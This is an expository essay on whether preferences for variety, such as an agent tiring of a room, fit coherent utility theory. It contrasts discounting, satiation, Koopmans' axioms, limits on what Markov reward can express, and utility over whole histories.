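# Utility That Falls the Longer an Agent Stays in a State: Discounting, Satiation and Coherence

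## What it means for a state to lose value with time

Decision theory represents an agent's preferences with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. In many models in economics and computer science, each situation has a fixed number, and the agent receives that number once for every period it spends there. But people often value a situation less the longer they have been in it. The third hour in a waiting room is worse than the first, and a job that absorbed someone in its first year may bore her in its tenth, although the job is the same. The question is whether a coherent utility function can represent such a preference and, if so, what has to change in the usual model.

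### States, histories and utility

Suppose time is divided into periods, such as days. A state is the agent's situation during one period, such as being in a particular room. A history is the whole sequence of states the agent passes through, including their order and timing. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines a history slightly more richly, as a finite sequence of observations and actions, because it is about reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. The difference hardly matters for an agent that wanders between rooms, since it sees which room it is in and can only stay or move.

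A preference compares two things the agent might get, either of which may be a lottery or a certainty. The agent values a lottery by its expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who wonders whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has utility 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not, which gives an expected utility of 4, so she should take it. If the utilities 5, 0 and 10 are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The gaps between utilities therefore matter as well as their order. The unit and zero point don't matter, because multiplying every outcome's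 utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes a choice.

An agent has a utility function if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, by a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that Bowling and colleagues restate for histories. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and its preferences do not run in a circle (transitivity). Mixing the same third option into both sides of a choice does not change which side it prefers (independence). For any option that lies between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as that option (continuity). In its most basic sense, "coherent" means meeting these conditions. The theorem leaves open whether the outcomes are single states or entire histories, which is an important choice.

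### The discounted sum

A history covers many periods, so the agent needs a way to get from the periods to a total. Call the utility it gets in a single period the utility flow. The usual rule adds the flows up and gives later ones less weight:

U = u(s₀) + δ·u(s₁) + δ²·u(s₂) + …

Here s₀ is the state in the present period, s₁ the state in the next, and so on, and u(s) is the flow of utility from being in s. The discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, a flow of 10 two periods ahead counts for 8.1 today. If δ = 1, the rule simply adds up the flows. Economists often start from a discount rate ρ instead, as *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) does, and then δ is 1/(1 + ρ).

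The formula goes back to an article that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) argues that Samuelson was mainly interested in measuring how much utility a person gets from each further unit of income, rather than in time. Ordinary market behaviour cannot reveal this amount because it shows only how a person ranks her options. Samuelson therefore imagined a person who receives a sum of money, can earn interest on what she has not yet spent, and spreads her spending over a stretch of time. An observer could infer the shape of her utility function from her pattern of spending, provided that she maximises a discounted total of the utilities of each moment. (Samuelson wrote this total as an integral over continuous time; the sum above is the version for separate periods.) He thought this assumption "completely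 arbitrary". It required, among other things, that at each instant a person's "satisfaction depends only upon the consumption at that time".

Economists adopted the formula almost at once anyway. Frederick and colleagues report that its standing rose further when Tjalling Koopmans derived it from a set of axioms in 1960. They call the assumption that troubled Samuelson consumption independence, and give the example that a person's preference between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight should not depend on whether she ate Italian last night. Neither Samuelson nor Koopmans believed this about real people. Samuelson remarked in 1952 that the wine he drank yesterday could be expected to affect his choice between wine and milk today.

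The assumption is more generally called separability over time, which means that the ranking of what happens in some periods does not depend on what happens in the others. Baucells and Sarin (2007) point out in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation* that the discounted sum therefore treats each period's utility as if the agent had no past, which matters for a bored agent.

### Two senses of "state"

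The word "state" has another meaning in decision theory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's umbrella example, a state is something outside the walker's control that affects how her decision turns out, in this case rain or no rain. Decision theorists call this a state of nature. The walker does not know whether it will rain, whereas an agent in a room knows where it is and can leave.

The confusion can mislead a literature search, because "state-dependent" preferences and utilities usually involve states of nature. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983), for instance, gives an expected utility theory for an agent whose preferences depend on the prevailing state of nature. If money would be worth less to someone when she is ill, a bet she makes on her own health reflects both how likely she thinks illness is and how much the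 winnings would mean to her in each case. The paper proposes axioms from which one can derive the probabilities and the utilities together. This problem does not involve how long she has already been ill, so it differs from that of a state losing value with time.

Baucells and Sarin use "state" in the sense needed to describe boredom. They treat a consumer's level of satiation as a "state variable", a quantity that describes her current condition and that her past consumption has raised or lowered. For an agent that tires of rooms, unqualified "state" means the agent's own situation.

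### Three ways for value to fall

That a state "loses value with time" can mean at least three things, and they lead to quite different behaviour.

In the mildest case, the utility flow shrinks but stays above zero. For example, a room might give 10 in the first period of a stay and, in each later period, half as much as in the one before. The duration n is the number of periods the agent has already spent in the room since it last entered, so n is 0 on arrival. The satiation factor λ is the number by which the flow is multiplied after each period, here 0.5. The flow is then 10·λⁿ. The total rises from 10 to 15 to 17.5 to 18.75, and approaches 10/(1 − λ) = 20 without reaching it. A longer stay is always better than a shorter one with nothing after it, so the agent has a reason to leave only if it has somewhere better to go.

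Things are otherwise if the flow turns negative. Suppose the room gives 10, then 6, 2, −2 and −6. The total rises to 18 after three periods and then drops back, to 16 and to 10. This agent walks out after the third period even if there is only an empty corridor outside, much as a diner stops eating when the next mouthful would make her feel sick. The location of zero now makes a difference, which may look odd after the remark that one can add a constant to utilities freely. But that freedom concerns the utilities of whole outcomes. Add 7 to the flow of every period in the room, and a five-period stay gains 35 while a three-period stay gains only 21, so the longer stay comes out ahead. The zero of a flow therefore has to stand for something definite, in this case the flow the agent gets in the corridor. (Add 7 to the corridor as well, and over any fixed number of periods the comparison is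 back where it was.)

Discounting is the remaining case, and the one people most often confuse with boredom. Here the room gives 10 in every period, and later periods count for less today only because they are later. With δ = 0.5, four periods are worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 = 18.75 from the standpoint of the first, the same total as in the room whose utility halves each period. But when the fourth period arrives, the discounting agent gets 10, whereas the satiated agent gets 1.25. A discounting agent with a choice between this room and one that always gives less would stay for good, although an observer would need more than a record of one unbroken stay to tell the two agents apart.

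Writers do not always distinguish discounting from satiation. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including changing tastes, and "time preference" only for the preference for immediate over delayed utility. Under their broad definition, satiation would be a kind of discounting. It is clearer to use "discounting" only for the lower weight given to later periods, and "satiation" for the fall in a state's flow of utility caused by time already spent in that state.

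Satiation also resembles the textbook idea of diminishing marginal utility. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that it makes sense for a rich man, though not for a pauper, to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, because each further ducat is worth less to someone who has more of them. This effect depends only on the amount someone has, whereas satiation depends on what they consumed in earlier periods. In an example from Baucells and Sarin, a trip to Hawaii may appeal less to someone who went there the year before. Satiation also wears off, over a time that depends on the good. The flow returns towards its first value while the agent is away, which gives a bored agent a reason to plan.

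### Two rooms

A small example brings the difficulty out. There are two rooms, A and B. In the first period of a stay, A gives 10 and B gives 6. In both, the flow halves with each further period (λ = 0.5). Leaving a room restores it fully, so that it is as good as new when the agent returns, and moving between rooms costs nothing. There is no discounting (δ = 1), which means that any fall in value comes from satiation alone. Over four periods, three of the agent's options look like this:

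| Rooms visited | Flow in each period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 18.75 |
| B, B, B, B | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | 11.25 |
| A, B, A, B | 10, 6, 10, 6 | 32 |

Alternating is far better than staying put, and no other sequence of four periods beats it. Leaving out a penalty for moving simplifies the example but makes little difference to this comparison. The alternating agent moves three times and gets 13.25 more utility than the agent that stays in A, so it would still do better if each move reduced its utility by 4. The assumption that a room's value recovers fully after one period away favors alternating more, since real satiation tends to fade gradually.

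Which room the agent prefers depends on how long it has already spent in each and on what choice it faces. When it arrives, and both rooms are fresh, a period in A is worth 10 and a period in B is worth 6, so it ranks A above B. After one period in A, another period there would be worth 5 while B is still worth 6, so it ranks B above A. It has learned nothing new in between, and it could have predicted the change when it arrived. If it had to stay in one room for four periods, it would choose A, for a total of 18.75 rather than 11.25. If it can move freely, it divides its time equally between the two.

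There are four answers, some of which are compatible. The first is that no fixed value for each state can express what this agent wants. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a related formal result, that a plain sum of rewards is enough only for preferences that satisfy an additivity axiom as well as von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The second is that the agent ranks whole histories rather than individual states. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments* similarly says that utility should be a function of all time and not of a frozen state. The third, simpler answer keeps the values attached to states but adds a small memory to each state, such as the duration n, much as Baucells and Sarin carry a level of satiation over from one period to the next. The fourth is that coherence over histories rules out too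 little for the agent's coherence to be worth much. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* argues that any course of behaviour is consistent with some utility function that rates the resulting history highest.

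## The view that no fixed value for each state can express it

Suppose a period in room A always has value a, a period in room B always has value b, and the agent would rather alternate (A, B, A, B and so on) than stay in either room forever. Alternating differs from staying in A only in the even-numbered periods, when it yields b instead of a, so b must be greater than a. It differs from staying in B only in the odd-numbered periods, when it yields a instead of b, so a must also be greater than b. No pair of numbers meets both conditions.

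Discounting does not help. By the discounted sum, alternating beats staying in A by

(b − a)·(δ + δ³ + δ⁵ + …)

and beats staying in B by

(a − b)·(1 + δ² + δ⁴ + …).

The sums of powers are positive for any discount factor above zero, so the two margins can't both be positive. Any other positive weights on the periods give the same result, including those of hyperbolic discounting, which fall steeply at first and then slowly. The result also holds for an agent that cares about its average utility per period, because alternating gives an average of (a + b)/2, which can't exceed both a and b.

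Values that depend on the date cannot express this preference either. If A is worth more on odd days and B on even days, then A, B, A, B is the best history but B, A, B, A is the worst, and the agent that tires of rooms likes both. In the earlier four-period example, the two alternating histories have a combined utility of 64, and the two staying histories only 30. Any rule that assigns a number to each room on each date and adds the numbers up must give the two pairs equal totals, because on every date each pair has one history with the agent in A and one with the agent in B. This rules out every utility function that is a sum of separate contributions from separate periods.

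The same pattern appears in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which compares formal languages for specifying a learning program's objective. One of its proofs uses a ranking of four policies (rules for choosing actions). Two policies that mix actions A and B both rank above one that always takes A and one that always takes B. No Markov reward (a reward that depends only on the present step) can produce this ranking, because the two mixed policies, averaged together, take each action as often as the other two do.

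### Rewards for moving

One reply is to reward moves rather than rooms. An agent that receives 1 whenever it changes rooms and 0 whenever it stays will alternate. This is still a Markov reward under the usual definition, which allows the reward to depend on the present state, the action and the next state. It works because the room the agent is leaving shows where it spent the last period.

That record goes back only one step. In the example, a second period in A gives 5 and a third gives 2.5, yet both follow the same move, from A to A, so a reward on moves must give them the same number. The error does not affect the agent's best behaviour here, since the agent never stays anywhere for two periods if it can help it. It does matter for an agent that tires more slowly. Let the satiation factor λ be 0.8, so that the flow falls by a fifth with each further period, and let A start at 10 and B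 at 4. As before, a room recovers fully once the agent leaves it. Three routines compare as follows:

| Routine, repeated without end | Flow in each period of one round | Average per period |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 10, 4 | 7 |
| A, A, B | 10, 8, 4 | 7.33 |
| A, A, A, B | 10, 8, 6.4, 4 | 7.1 |

Longer stays in either room do worse. This agent wants to spend exactly two periods in A, leave for one, and come back.

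No reward on moves can make that its single best plan, because every finite Markov decision problem has at least one optimal policy that depends only on the present state. Markov decision problems are the standard model of reinforcement learning. A finite one consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a Markov reward, a discount factor below 1, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. These problems are called Markov because what happens next is assumed to depend on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

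In the two-room case, the agent faces the same rewards and the same possible futures every time it is in A, so a choice that is optimal there in one period is optimal there in every period. Suppose "stay for two periods, then leave" earns the highest total the agent can get starting from A. Then staying must be optimal in A, because the agent does it in the first period, and leaving must be optimal too, because the agent does it in the second. The agent would therefore lose nothing by always leaving after one period, or by never leaving at all. The two-period plan can tie with those simpler plans but can never beat them. Randomising doesn't make the agent reliably stay for two periods either. An agent that leaves A with probability one half in each period will stay for two periods on average, but half its stays will last one period and some will last ten.

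### Which axiom the bored agent breaks

The discounted sum depends on conditions that a bored agent does not meet. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) set out to show that a few simple postulates about infinite consumption programmes imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. The relevant postulates here are stationarity and the absence of complementarity between periods.

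Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, state stationarity as follows. For any first-period consumption c and any programmes x and y,

c followed by x is at least as good as c followed by y, if and only if x is at least as good as y.

In other words, dropping a shared first period and bringing everything else forward by one period doesn't change the ranking. To test the agent with halving flows, suppose it leaves the rooms for an empty corridor, where the flow is 0 forever. One period in A and then the corridor gives 10, against 6 for one period in B and then the corridor, so the agent prefers A. If both programmes begin with an extra period in A, then A, A, corridor gives 15 and A, B, corridor gives 16, so the ranking reverses.

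HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* gives formulas for the two conditions that make up the absence of complementarity. The agent's ranking of first periods must not depend on what comes later, and its ranking of later programmes must not depend on the first period. The tired agent violates the second condition, because it ranks A above B, 16 to 9, after a period in B, but ranks B above A after a period in A.

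Bleichrodt and colleagues use a weaker version of this postulate, which requires only that trade-offs between today and tomorrow be independent of everything after tomorrow. The agent violates this version too. If it will spend the third period in A, it prefers to start with A then B (total 26) rather than B then A (total 21). If it will spend the third period in B, it prefers to start with B then A (total 22) rather than A then B (total 19). Its preferences about earlier periods therefore depend on later ones as well, just as a diner who has booked a Thai restaurant for Friday has a reason to eat Italian on Thursday.

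Every agent that maximises a discounted sum meets all these conditions, so an agent that fails even one of them is not maximising such a sum. Proving the converse, that any agent meeting the conditions maximises a discounted sum, turned out to be harder than Koopmans thought. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that he never stated which programmes the preferences covered, and that his axioms put an unintended bound on utility. They repair the theorem with conditions on how the agent treats the far future. They also call stationarity the most critical condition of the model empirically, since its violations led economists to hyperbolic discounting and similar models. Those models give up stationarity but keep a fixed utility for each period's consumption, so the argument from the first paragraph still applies to them. Modelling boredom requires dropping the condition on complementarity.

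### The same condition for gambles

Bowling and colleagues state a related condition for agents that choose between gambles on histories. Their name for it is temporal γ-indifference, γ being their letter for the discount factor δ. Let t be one step of experience, let G and H be any two histories (or lotteries over histories), and write t·G for the history in which t comes first and G follows. The axiom requires that the agent be indifferent between two gambles:

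[1/(1 + δ(t))]·(t·G) + [δ(t)/(1 + δ(t))]·H  ~  [1/(1 + δ(t))]·(t·H) + [δ(t)/(1 + δ(t))]·G

The fractions are probabilities, and δ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may vary with the kind of step. In terms of utilities, the formula becomes u(t·G) − u(t·H) = δ(t)·(u(G) − u(H)). Putting the same step in front of two histories can therefore shrink the difference between their utilities, but cannot widen or reverse it.

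For example, when δ(t) = 1, each gamble is a fair coin flip between G and H, and the agent must go through t before one of the two. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent to which history t delays, even if it much prefers G to H.

Let G be a period in A, H a period in B, and t another period in A. The first coin flip is between two periods in A, worth 15, and one period in B, worth 6. The second is between a period in A followed by one in B, worth 16, and a single period in A, worth 10. The expected utilities are 10.5 and 13, so the agent is not indifferent. It prefers the extra period in A to come before B, where it doesn't lower the value of the next period, rather than before A, where it does. Changing δ(t) doesn't help, because the first gamble has expected utility (15 + 6δ)/(1 + δ) and the second (16 + 10δ)/(1 + δ), which is larger for every δ ≥ 0. G is worth 4 more than H on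 its own but 1 less after a period in A, so indifference would require a discount factor of −1/4.

Bowling and colleagues prove that this axiom and the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern are together necessary and sufficient for a utility function of the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + δ(t)·u(h),

where h is whatever follows the step t and r is a Markov reward. With the four conditions alone, a reward still exists, but in general it depends on the entire history up to that point. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom to the ordinary case by requiring one discount factor for all steps, which makes it stricter still.

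### How much a Markov reward can express

The two-room example is a special case of a more general limit. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who must convey a task to a learning agent by choosing a reward function. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering over policies, and an ordering over histories of a given length. For each kind, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

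One of Abel and colleagues' examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Two policies are acceptable: action 1 in the left state and action 2 in the right, or the reverse. If a reward makes both policies optimal, then each action is optimal in each state, because one of the acceptable policies uses it there. But then using action 1 everywhere is also optimal, as is using action 2 everywhere, and these are the policies Alice wanted to exclude. As with the two rooms, the value of a choice in one place depends on the choice made in the other. Abel and colleagues also show that letting Alice choose the discount factor along with the reward does not remove the problem in general.

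They then checked how common such tasks are. In small environments, most of them with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and counted how many a Markov reward could express. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed, and the share that could fell as the policies in a set grew less alike. This is decent evidence that the failures also occur outside contrived cases, though a random set of policies is a poor stand-in for what a person would want. Their more useful result is an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists.

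Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, put the matter in terms borrowed from linguistics. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, any more than an isolated mark on paper does. Rewards are the syntax in which someone writes a goal down, and the goal's meaning is the ranking of behaviour that the rewards produce. Some rankings simply have no expression in a given language. (Abel and Ho restate the 2021 theorem informally as holding in every finite environment. That is too strong. With one state and two actions, a Markov reward can express any set of acceptable policies, and the original theorem claims only that some environments contain inexpressible tasks.)

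Their table of goal languages lists several as more expressive than Markov reward, including average reward and temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "at some point, visit B". But *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* gives a case that Markov reward can express and average reward cannot. In it, two policies differ only in actions they take at most once, and a long-run average ignores anything that happens once. Average reward also fails for the two rooms, as the arithmetic at the start showed. The successful languages all have some way to keep track of what has already happened.

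### A discount factor for each state

A natural repair is to give room A its own discount factor, which keeps fixed values and adds no memory. This might represent satiation, because discounting also makes later periods of a stay count for less.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a separate reason for letting the discount factor vary. He imagines someone who will walk along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths and can jump down a level but never climb back. The walker values the low path at 100, the middle at 0 and the high path at 50. Nothing about this seems irrational. Yet when Pitis fits a model with a fixed discount factor of 0.9 to the high path and four other routes, it values the low path at −30 and the middle at −20. These values are far off and in the wrong order. He shows that the order is wrong for every fixed factor below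 1.

He therefore asks what a rational agent's utility must look like, starting from seven axioms. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions in slightly different form. The fifth makes the agent indifferent between policies that lead to the same course of events. The sixth is dynamic consistency, which means that the agent still prefers its earlier plan when the time comes to carry it out. The seventh requires that what happens far enough in the future make less and less difference. From these he derives the rule

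U = r(s, a) + δ(s, a)·E[U′],

where s is the present state, a the action, and E[U′] the expected utility of everything from the next state on. The factor δ(s, a) depends on the state and action, and it may exceed 1 in places as long as the future shrinks in the long run.

If room A gives 10 in every period and has a discount factor of 0.5, an unbroken stay there is worth as much, seen from arrival, as it is to the satiated agent, just as with ordinary discounting at 0.5. But the factor still applies after the agent leaves. If the agent moves to B after three periods in A, the 6 it gets there counts for only 0.75 from the standpoint of arrival in A, whereas the satiated agent counts it in full. Time in A therefore lowers the value of everything that comes after it, although being tired of one room doesn't make a person value other things less.

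It goes wrong in behaviour too. Write V(A) and V(B) for the best totals the agent can get starting from each room, with a factor of 0.5 in B as well. Then

V(A) = 10 + 0.5·(the larger of V(A) and V(B)),

V(B) = 6 + 0.5·(the larger of V(A) and V(B)),

which gives V(A) = 20 and V(B) = 16. The agent stays in A. After one period it faces the same comparison, 20 against 16, and after a hundred periods it is still 20 against 16. Other numbers could make it leave at once and settle in B, but nothing could make it want to stay at first and want to leave later.

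A factor above 1 on leaving A could undo the shrinkage, but any fixed factor is right for only one length of stay. The weight halves between one period in A and the next, so restoring B to full weight takes a factor of 1 after one period, 2 after two and 4 after three. If the factor is fixed at 2 and leaving B has a factor of 1, the agent can do better by switching between A and B every period, which doubles the weight of its whole future with each round trip. The total then grows without limit, which Pitis's seventh axiom forbids.

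Pitis proves that, for any utility that satisfies his axioms and has an optimal policy, and for any fixed discount factor below 1, exactly one reward function gives an ordinary Markov decision problem the same optimal policy and the same optimal values. Variable discount factors can therefore change how an agent ranks inferior plans, as they do on the cliff, but they add nothing to what it can be made to do when it acts optimally, so they still can't make it spend two periods in A and then leave.

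The obstacle is an assumption Pitis makes before the axioms, which he calls Markov preference: how the agent ranks possible futures must not depend on the time or on its history. Without it, he notes, different histories leading to the same state could reverse a preference, and a tired agent is a case of exactly that. (He also shows how to satisfy the assumption by enlarging the state, which amounts in the case of the rooms to adding the duration of the stay.)

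### Why the past might not matter

The argument so far shows that a bored agent does not fit a model that gives each state a fixed value. Someone could accept this and conclude that the agent is at fault, because the past has no bearing on what is worth choosing now. They might give several reasons for this view, some better than others.

An agent can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition for gambles without satisfying separability over time. Independence rests on the idea that whatever two options have in common should not decide between them, and dropping a shared first period looks sensible for the same reason. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should still do so when a coin flip might give her chocolate instead of either. She will get the chocolate or the fruit, never both, so the chocolate cannot affect how the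 apple tastes. But an agent lives through every period of a history, and chocolate eaten just before an apple may well affect how the apple tastes. The agent in the two rooms satisfies independence but not separability, provided it ranks gambles by the expected total of its flows.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* offers a better reason, but its argument is sound only if the state includes everything now true that bears on value. In a world where the present state contains all the information needed to predict the future, it seems reasonable that it should also contain all the information needed to compare futures. The paper turns this into an axiom of memorylessness, by which an agent may ignore its past when comparing what lies ahead. If the state is just the room the agent is in, it predicts where the agent can go next, however long the agent has been there, but not how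 much the agent will enjoy the next period. That enjoyment also depends on the agent's weariness, which is a present fact about the agent even though past events caused it. The argument therefore doesn't support giving each room a fixed value.

A related argument is that the past should not count because no one can change it. It is a mistake to sit through a dull film because the ticket was expensive, since the money is gone either way. Time already spent in A is gone too, but unlike the ticket price, it has changed what the next hour in A would be like. The harder case is someone who enjoys her tenth year in a job as much as her first but wants to leave because she thinks a life with several jobs is better than a life with one. Her past years in the job don't change how much she enjoys it now, so a defender of separability can fairly ask why they should count. She can answer that she values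 her life as a whole, not each year separately. Whether that answer is good is a question about value that the mathematics cannot settle.

The remaining reasons for assuming separability are practical. An agent that spends twenty periods in two rooms can have over a million histories, and Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards for whole histories are a reasonable thing for a program to learn. A memoryless agent needs just two numbers for each possible transition, a reward and a multiplier. Pitis argues that without strong assumptions about the structure of preferences, one could infer little about future behaviour from past experience, and learning would be impossible. Economists had similar motives. Becker and Boyd report that additive utility dominated the study of economic dynamics because it simplified the mathematics, while researchers set aside the question of whether it was plausible.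 These are good reasons for someone building or solving a model to want separability, but they do not give a person who gets bored a reason to change their preferences.

Pitis acknowledges that the discounted model describes people badly, citing Frederick and colleagues' conclusion that it has little empirical support. He argues that people regularly violate rationality, so a poor fit to human behaviour does not invalidate discounting as a standard. That is a fair reply where the behaviour is a mistake, but the agent that alternates between two rooms has made no apparent mistake. It foresaw that it would tire of A, planned for it, and ended up better off.

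## The view that whole histories, not states, are what an agent values

Philosophers of decision theory have a standard reply to the problem with fixed values, which is that rooms are the wrong things to assign utilities to. Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines a final outcome as "a description of the world that captures everything that the agent cares about". Utilities belong to final outcomes, and the agent chooses between lotteries over them. For a bored agent, "being in room A" is not a final outcome, because it omits whether this is the agent's first period there or its fifth, which a complete history of rooms would include.

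Abram Demski, the LessWrong commenter mentioned earlier, writes on the theory of rational agents and wanted utility to be a function of all time. He added that one purpose of utility theory is to represent the preferences people think they have, and that a formalism too narrow to represent them fails at that purpose even if it predicts behaviour well.

If any detail could distinguish two outcomes, though, finer descriptions could explain away any inconsistency. This is why critics charge that the appeal to histories makes coherence an empty requirement. Gustafsson's rule limits which details count by treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. It isn't irrational to care whether an hour in a waiting room is the first or the third, so histories that differ in this respect are different outcomes.

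### The axioms with histories as outcomes

The four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) apply to lotteries over histories as they do to any others. To state the last two precisely, let L, M and N be any such lotteries, and let p be a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Write L ≽ M when the agent finds L at least as good as M, and L ~ M when it is indifferent between them.

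- Independence: L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then some probability q, which may be 0 or 1, makes qL + (1 − q)N ~ M.

None of the four conditions refers to time or to anything else inside a history, so, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* notes, these conditions alone allow any ordering of histories. In its example, an agent can reach a junction by two routes and then has two ways to go on. It may prefer one way after the first route and the other after the second.

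The two rooms fit easily into this framework. With the original numbers (10 for A, 6 for B, halving flows and no discounting), there are eight histories over three periods:

| History | Flow in each period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, A | 10, 6, 10 | 26 |
| B, A, B | 6, 10, 6 | 22 |
| A, A, B | 10, 5, 6 | 21 |
| B, A, A | 6, 10, 5 | 21 |
| A, B, B | 10, 6, 3 | 19 |
| B, B, A | 6, 3, 10 | 19 |
| A, A, A | 10, 5, 2.5 | 17.5 |
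| B, B, B | 6, 3, 1.5 | 10.5 |

Each history has one number, so the ranking is complete and has no cycles. The agent moves from A to B and then back to A. It uses the same ranking both times, and both moves take it towards the top-ranked history. The first move is a choice among histories that begin with A. The best of these that continues with B is worth 26, and the best that continues with A is worth 21. The second move is a choice between ABA, worth 26, and ABB, worth 19. An observer who recorded only the rooms might think the agent's preferences were cyclic, because it gave up A for B and then B for A.

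The ranking extends to lotteries by expected utility. An even chance of AAA or ABA is worth (17.5 + 26)/2 = 21.75, so the agent prefers BAB for certain, which is worth 22. If the chance of ABA rises to 9/17, or about 0.53, the gamble is exactly as good as BAB, as continuity requires. Independence holds too. Suppose a coin flip gives the agent BBB on heads and either BAB or the even gamble on tails. The flip is worth 16.25 with BAB on tails and 16.125 with the gamble, so the order is unchanged.

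The agent could arrive at these utilities without thinking about flows. It would assign 1 to the best history, ABA, and 0 to the worst, BBB. For each of the other histories, it would then find the chance of ABA (with BBB otherwise) that is as good as getting that history for certain. That chance is about 0.74 for BAB and 0.45 for AAA. These are the totals in the table on a different scale.

Adding up flows is therefore an extra assumption, even when the flows depend on the past. A second agent could rank the eight histories in the same order but have a utility equal to the square of the total. It would value ABA at 676, AAA at 306.25 and BAB at 484. The even gamble between ABA and AAA would be worth about 491 to this agent, so it would take the gamble over BAB. It would also meet all four conditions and follow the same best plan when nothing is uncertain. Megiddo (2023), in *Remarks on Utility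 in Repeated Bets*, argues that for repeated bets with money prizes, the common assumption that the utilities of the stages add up is inconsistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. For example, if someone's utility for money is its square root, winning 100 is worth 10, but winning it twice is worth √200, or about 14, rather than the 20 that adding the two utilities would give.

### What becomes of the utility of a single period

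If utility belongs to histories, the utilities of single periods might help determine it or might be unnecessary. In *Aggregating utility across time*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz first considers adding them up, which he thinks goes wrong when a choice affects the number of periods. A long enough life of barely tolerable periods has a higher total than a short and happy one, yet preferring the short life is surely not irrational. He also objects that the verdict depends on the zero point, but this is harmless if zero marks a definite level, such as the flow in the empty corridor. Neither objection affects the table above, because every history in it lasts three periods.

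Averaging avoids both complaints but gives worse results in other cases. Schwarz points out that a long run of periods at −10 has a higher average than a single period at −11, so an agent that maximises the average would choose the long run. After six periods at 10, it would also prefer one final period at −5 (a lifetime average of about 7.9) to three fairly good ones at 3 (about 7.7).

Many philosophers and economists instead give a series of choices a single outcome, such as winning a game of chess, whose utility doesn't depend on how the player got there. Schwarz objects that a chess player may well care how she got there, perhaps because she enjoyed a novel position on move 23. A bored agent certainly does, since four of the eight histories end in A and their totals range from 17.5 to 26.

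Schwarz concludes that the outcome is the final stage together with everything before it, and that its utility need not break up into utilities of the stages. Its utility measures how strongly the agent prefers that whole sequence to others, not how much the agent likes each period when it comes. Preferences can change along the way, so he adds that the agent should make its first choice by the preferences it has at that time and treat its later choices much as it would treat someone else's. Whether a bored agent's preferences change in that sense is a separate question, but they don't change in the table.

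Giving up the utilities of single periods has disadvantages. The numbers 10, 6 and 0.5, with the rule for recovery, determine all eight totals and the total of every longer history. Eight utilities assigned directly to whole histories don't determine how the agent values a fourth period. The agent's policy also becomes harder to describe, because in general it has to depend on the entire past.

It also becomes unclear how much the agent got out of any one period. Take 3 from the flow of every first period in the table and add 3 to every second one. All eight totals stay the same, so no preference among these histories can reveal which set of flows is right. Bowling and colleagues get around this by also comparing histories of different lengths. They define the reward for a step t after a history h as the utility it adds:

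r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h followed by t. In the two rooms, AA is worth 15 and AAA is worth 17.5, so the reward for a third straight period in A is 2.5. AB is worth 16 and ABA is worth 26, so the reward for a period in A after one in B is 10. These rewards equal the original flows. But Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

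Even when the agent can compute this difference, it need not measure enjoyment. The woman in the earlier example enjoys her tenth year in a job as much as her first but thinks a life with several jobs is better. A new job adds more to the utility of her life than an eleventh year in the old one, although she would feel no better in it. The same utility over histories could represent someone who is tired of her work, so we can't tell from the utility alone which of them it describes.

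### Variety as relief and variety as a value

That distinction matters for the online essay *Utopic Nightmares*, which suggests that people might one day edit boredom out of their lives, once new technology no longer improves the human condition enough to make up for the discomfort of being bored. If variety is only a remedy for boredom, people who can't get bored don't need it.

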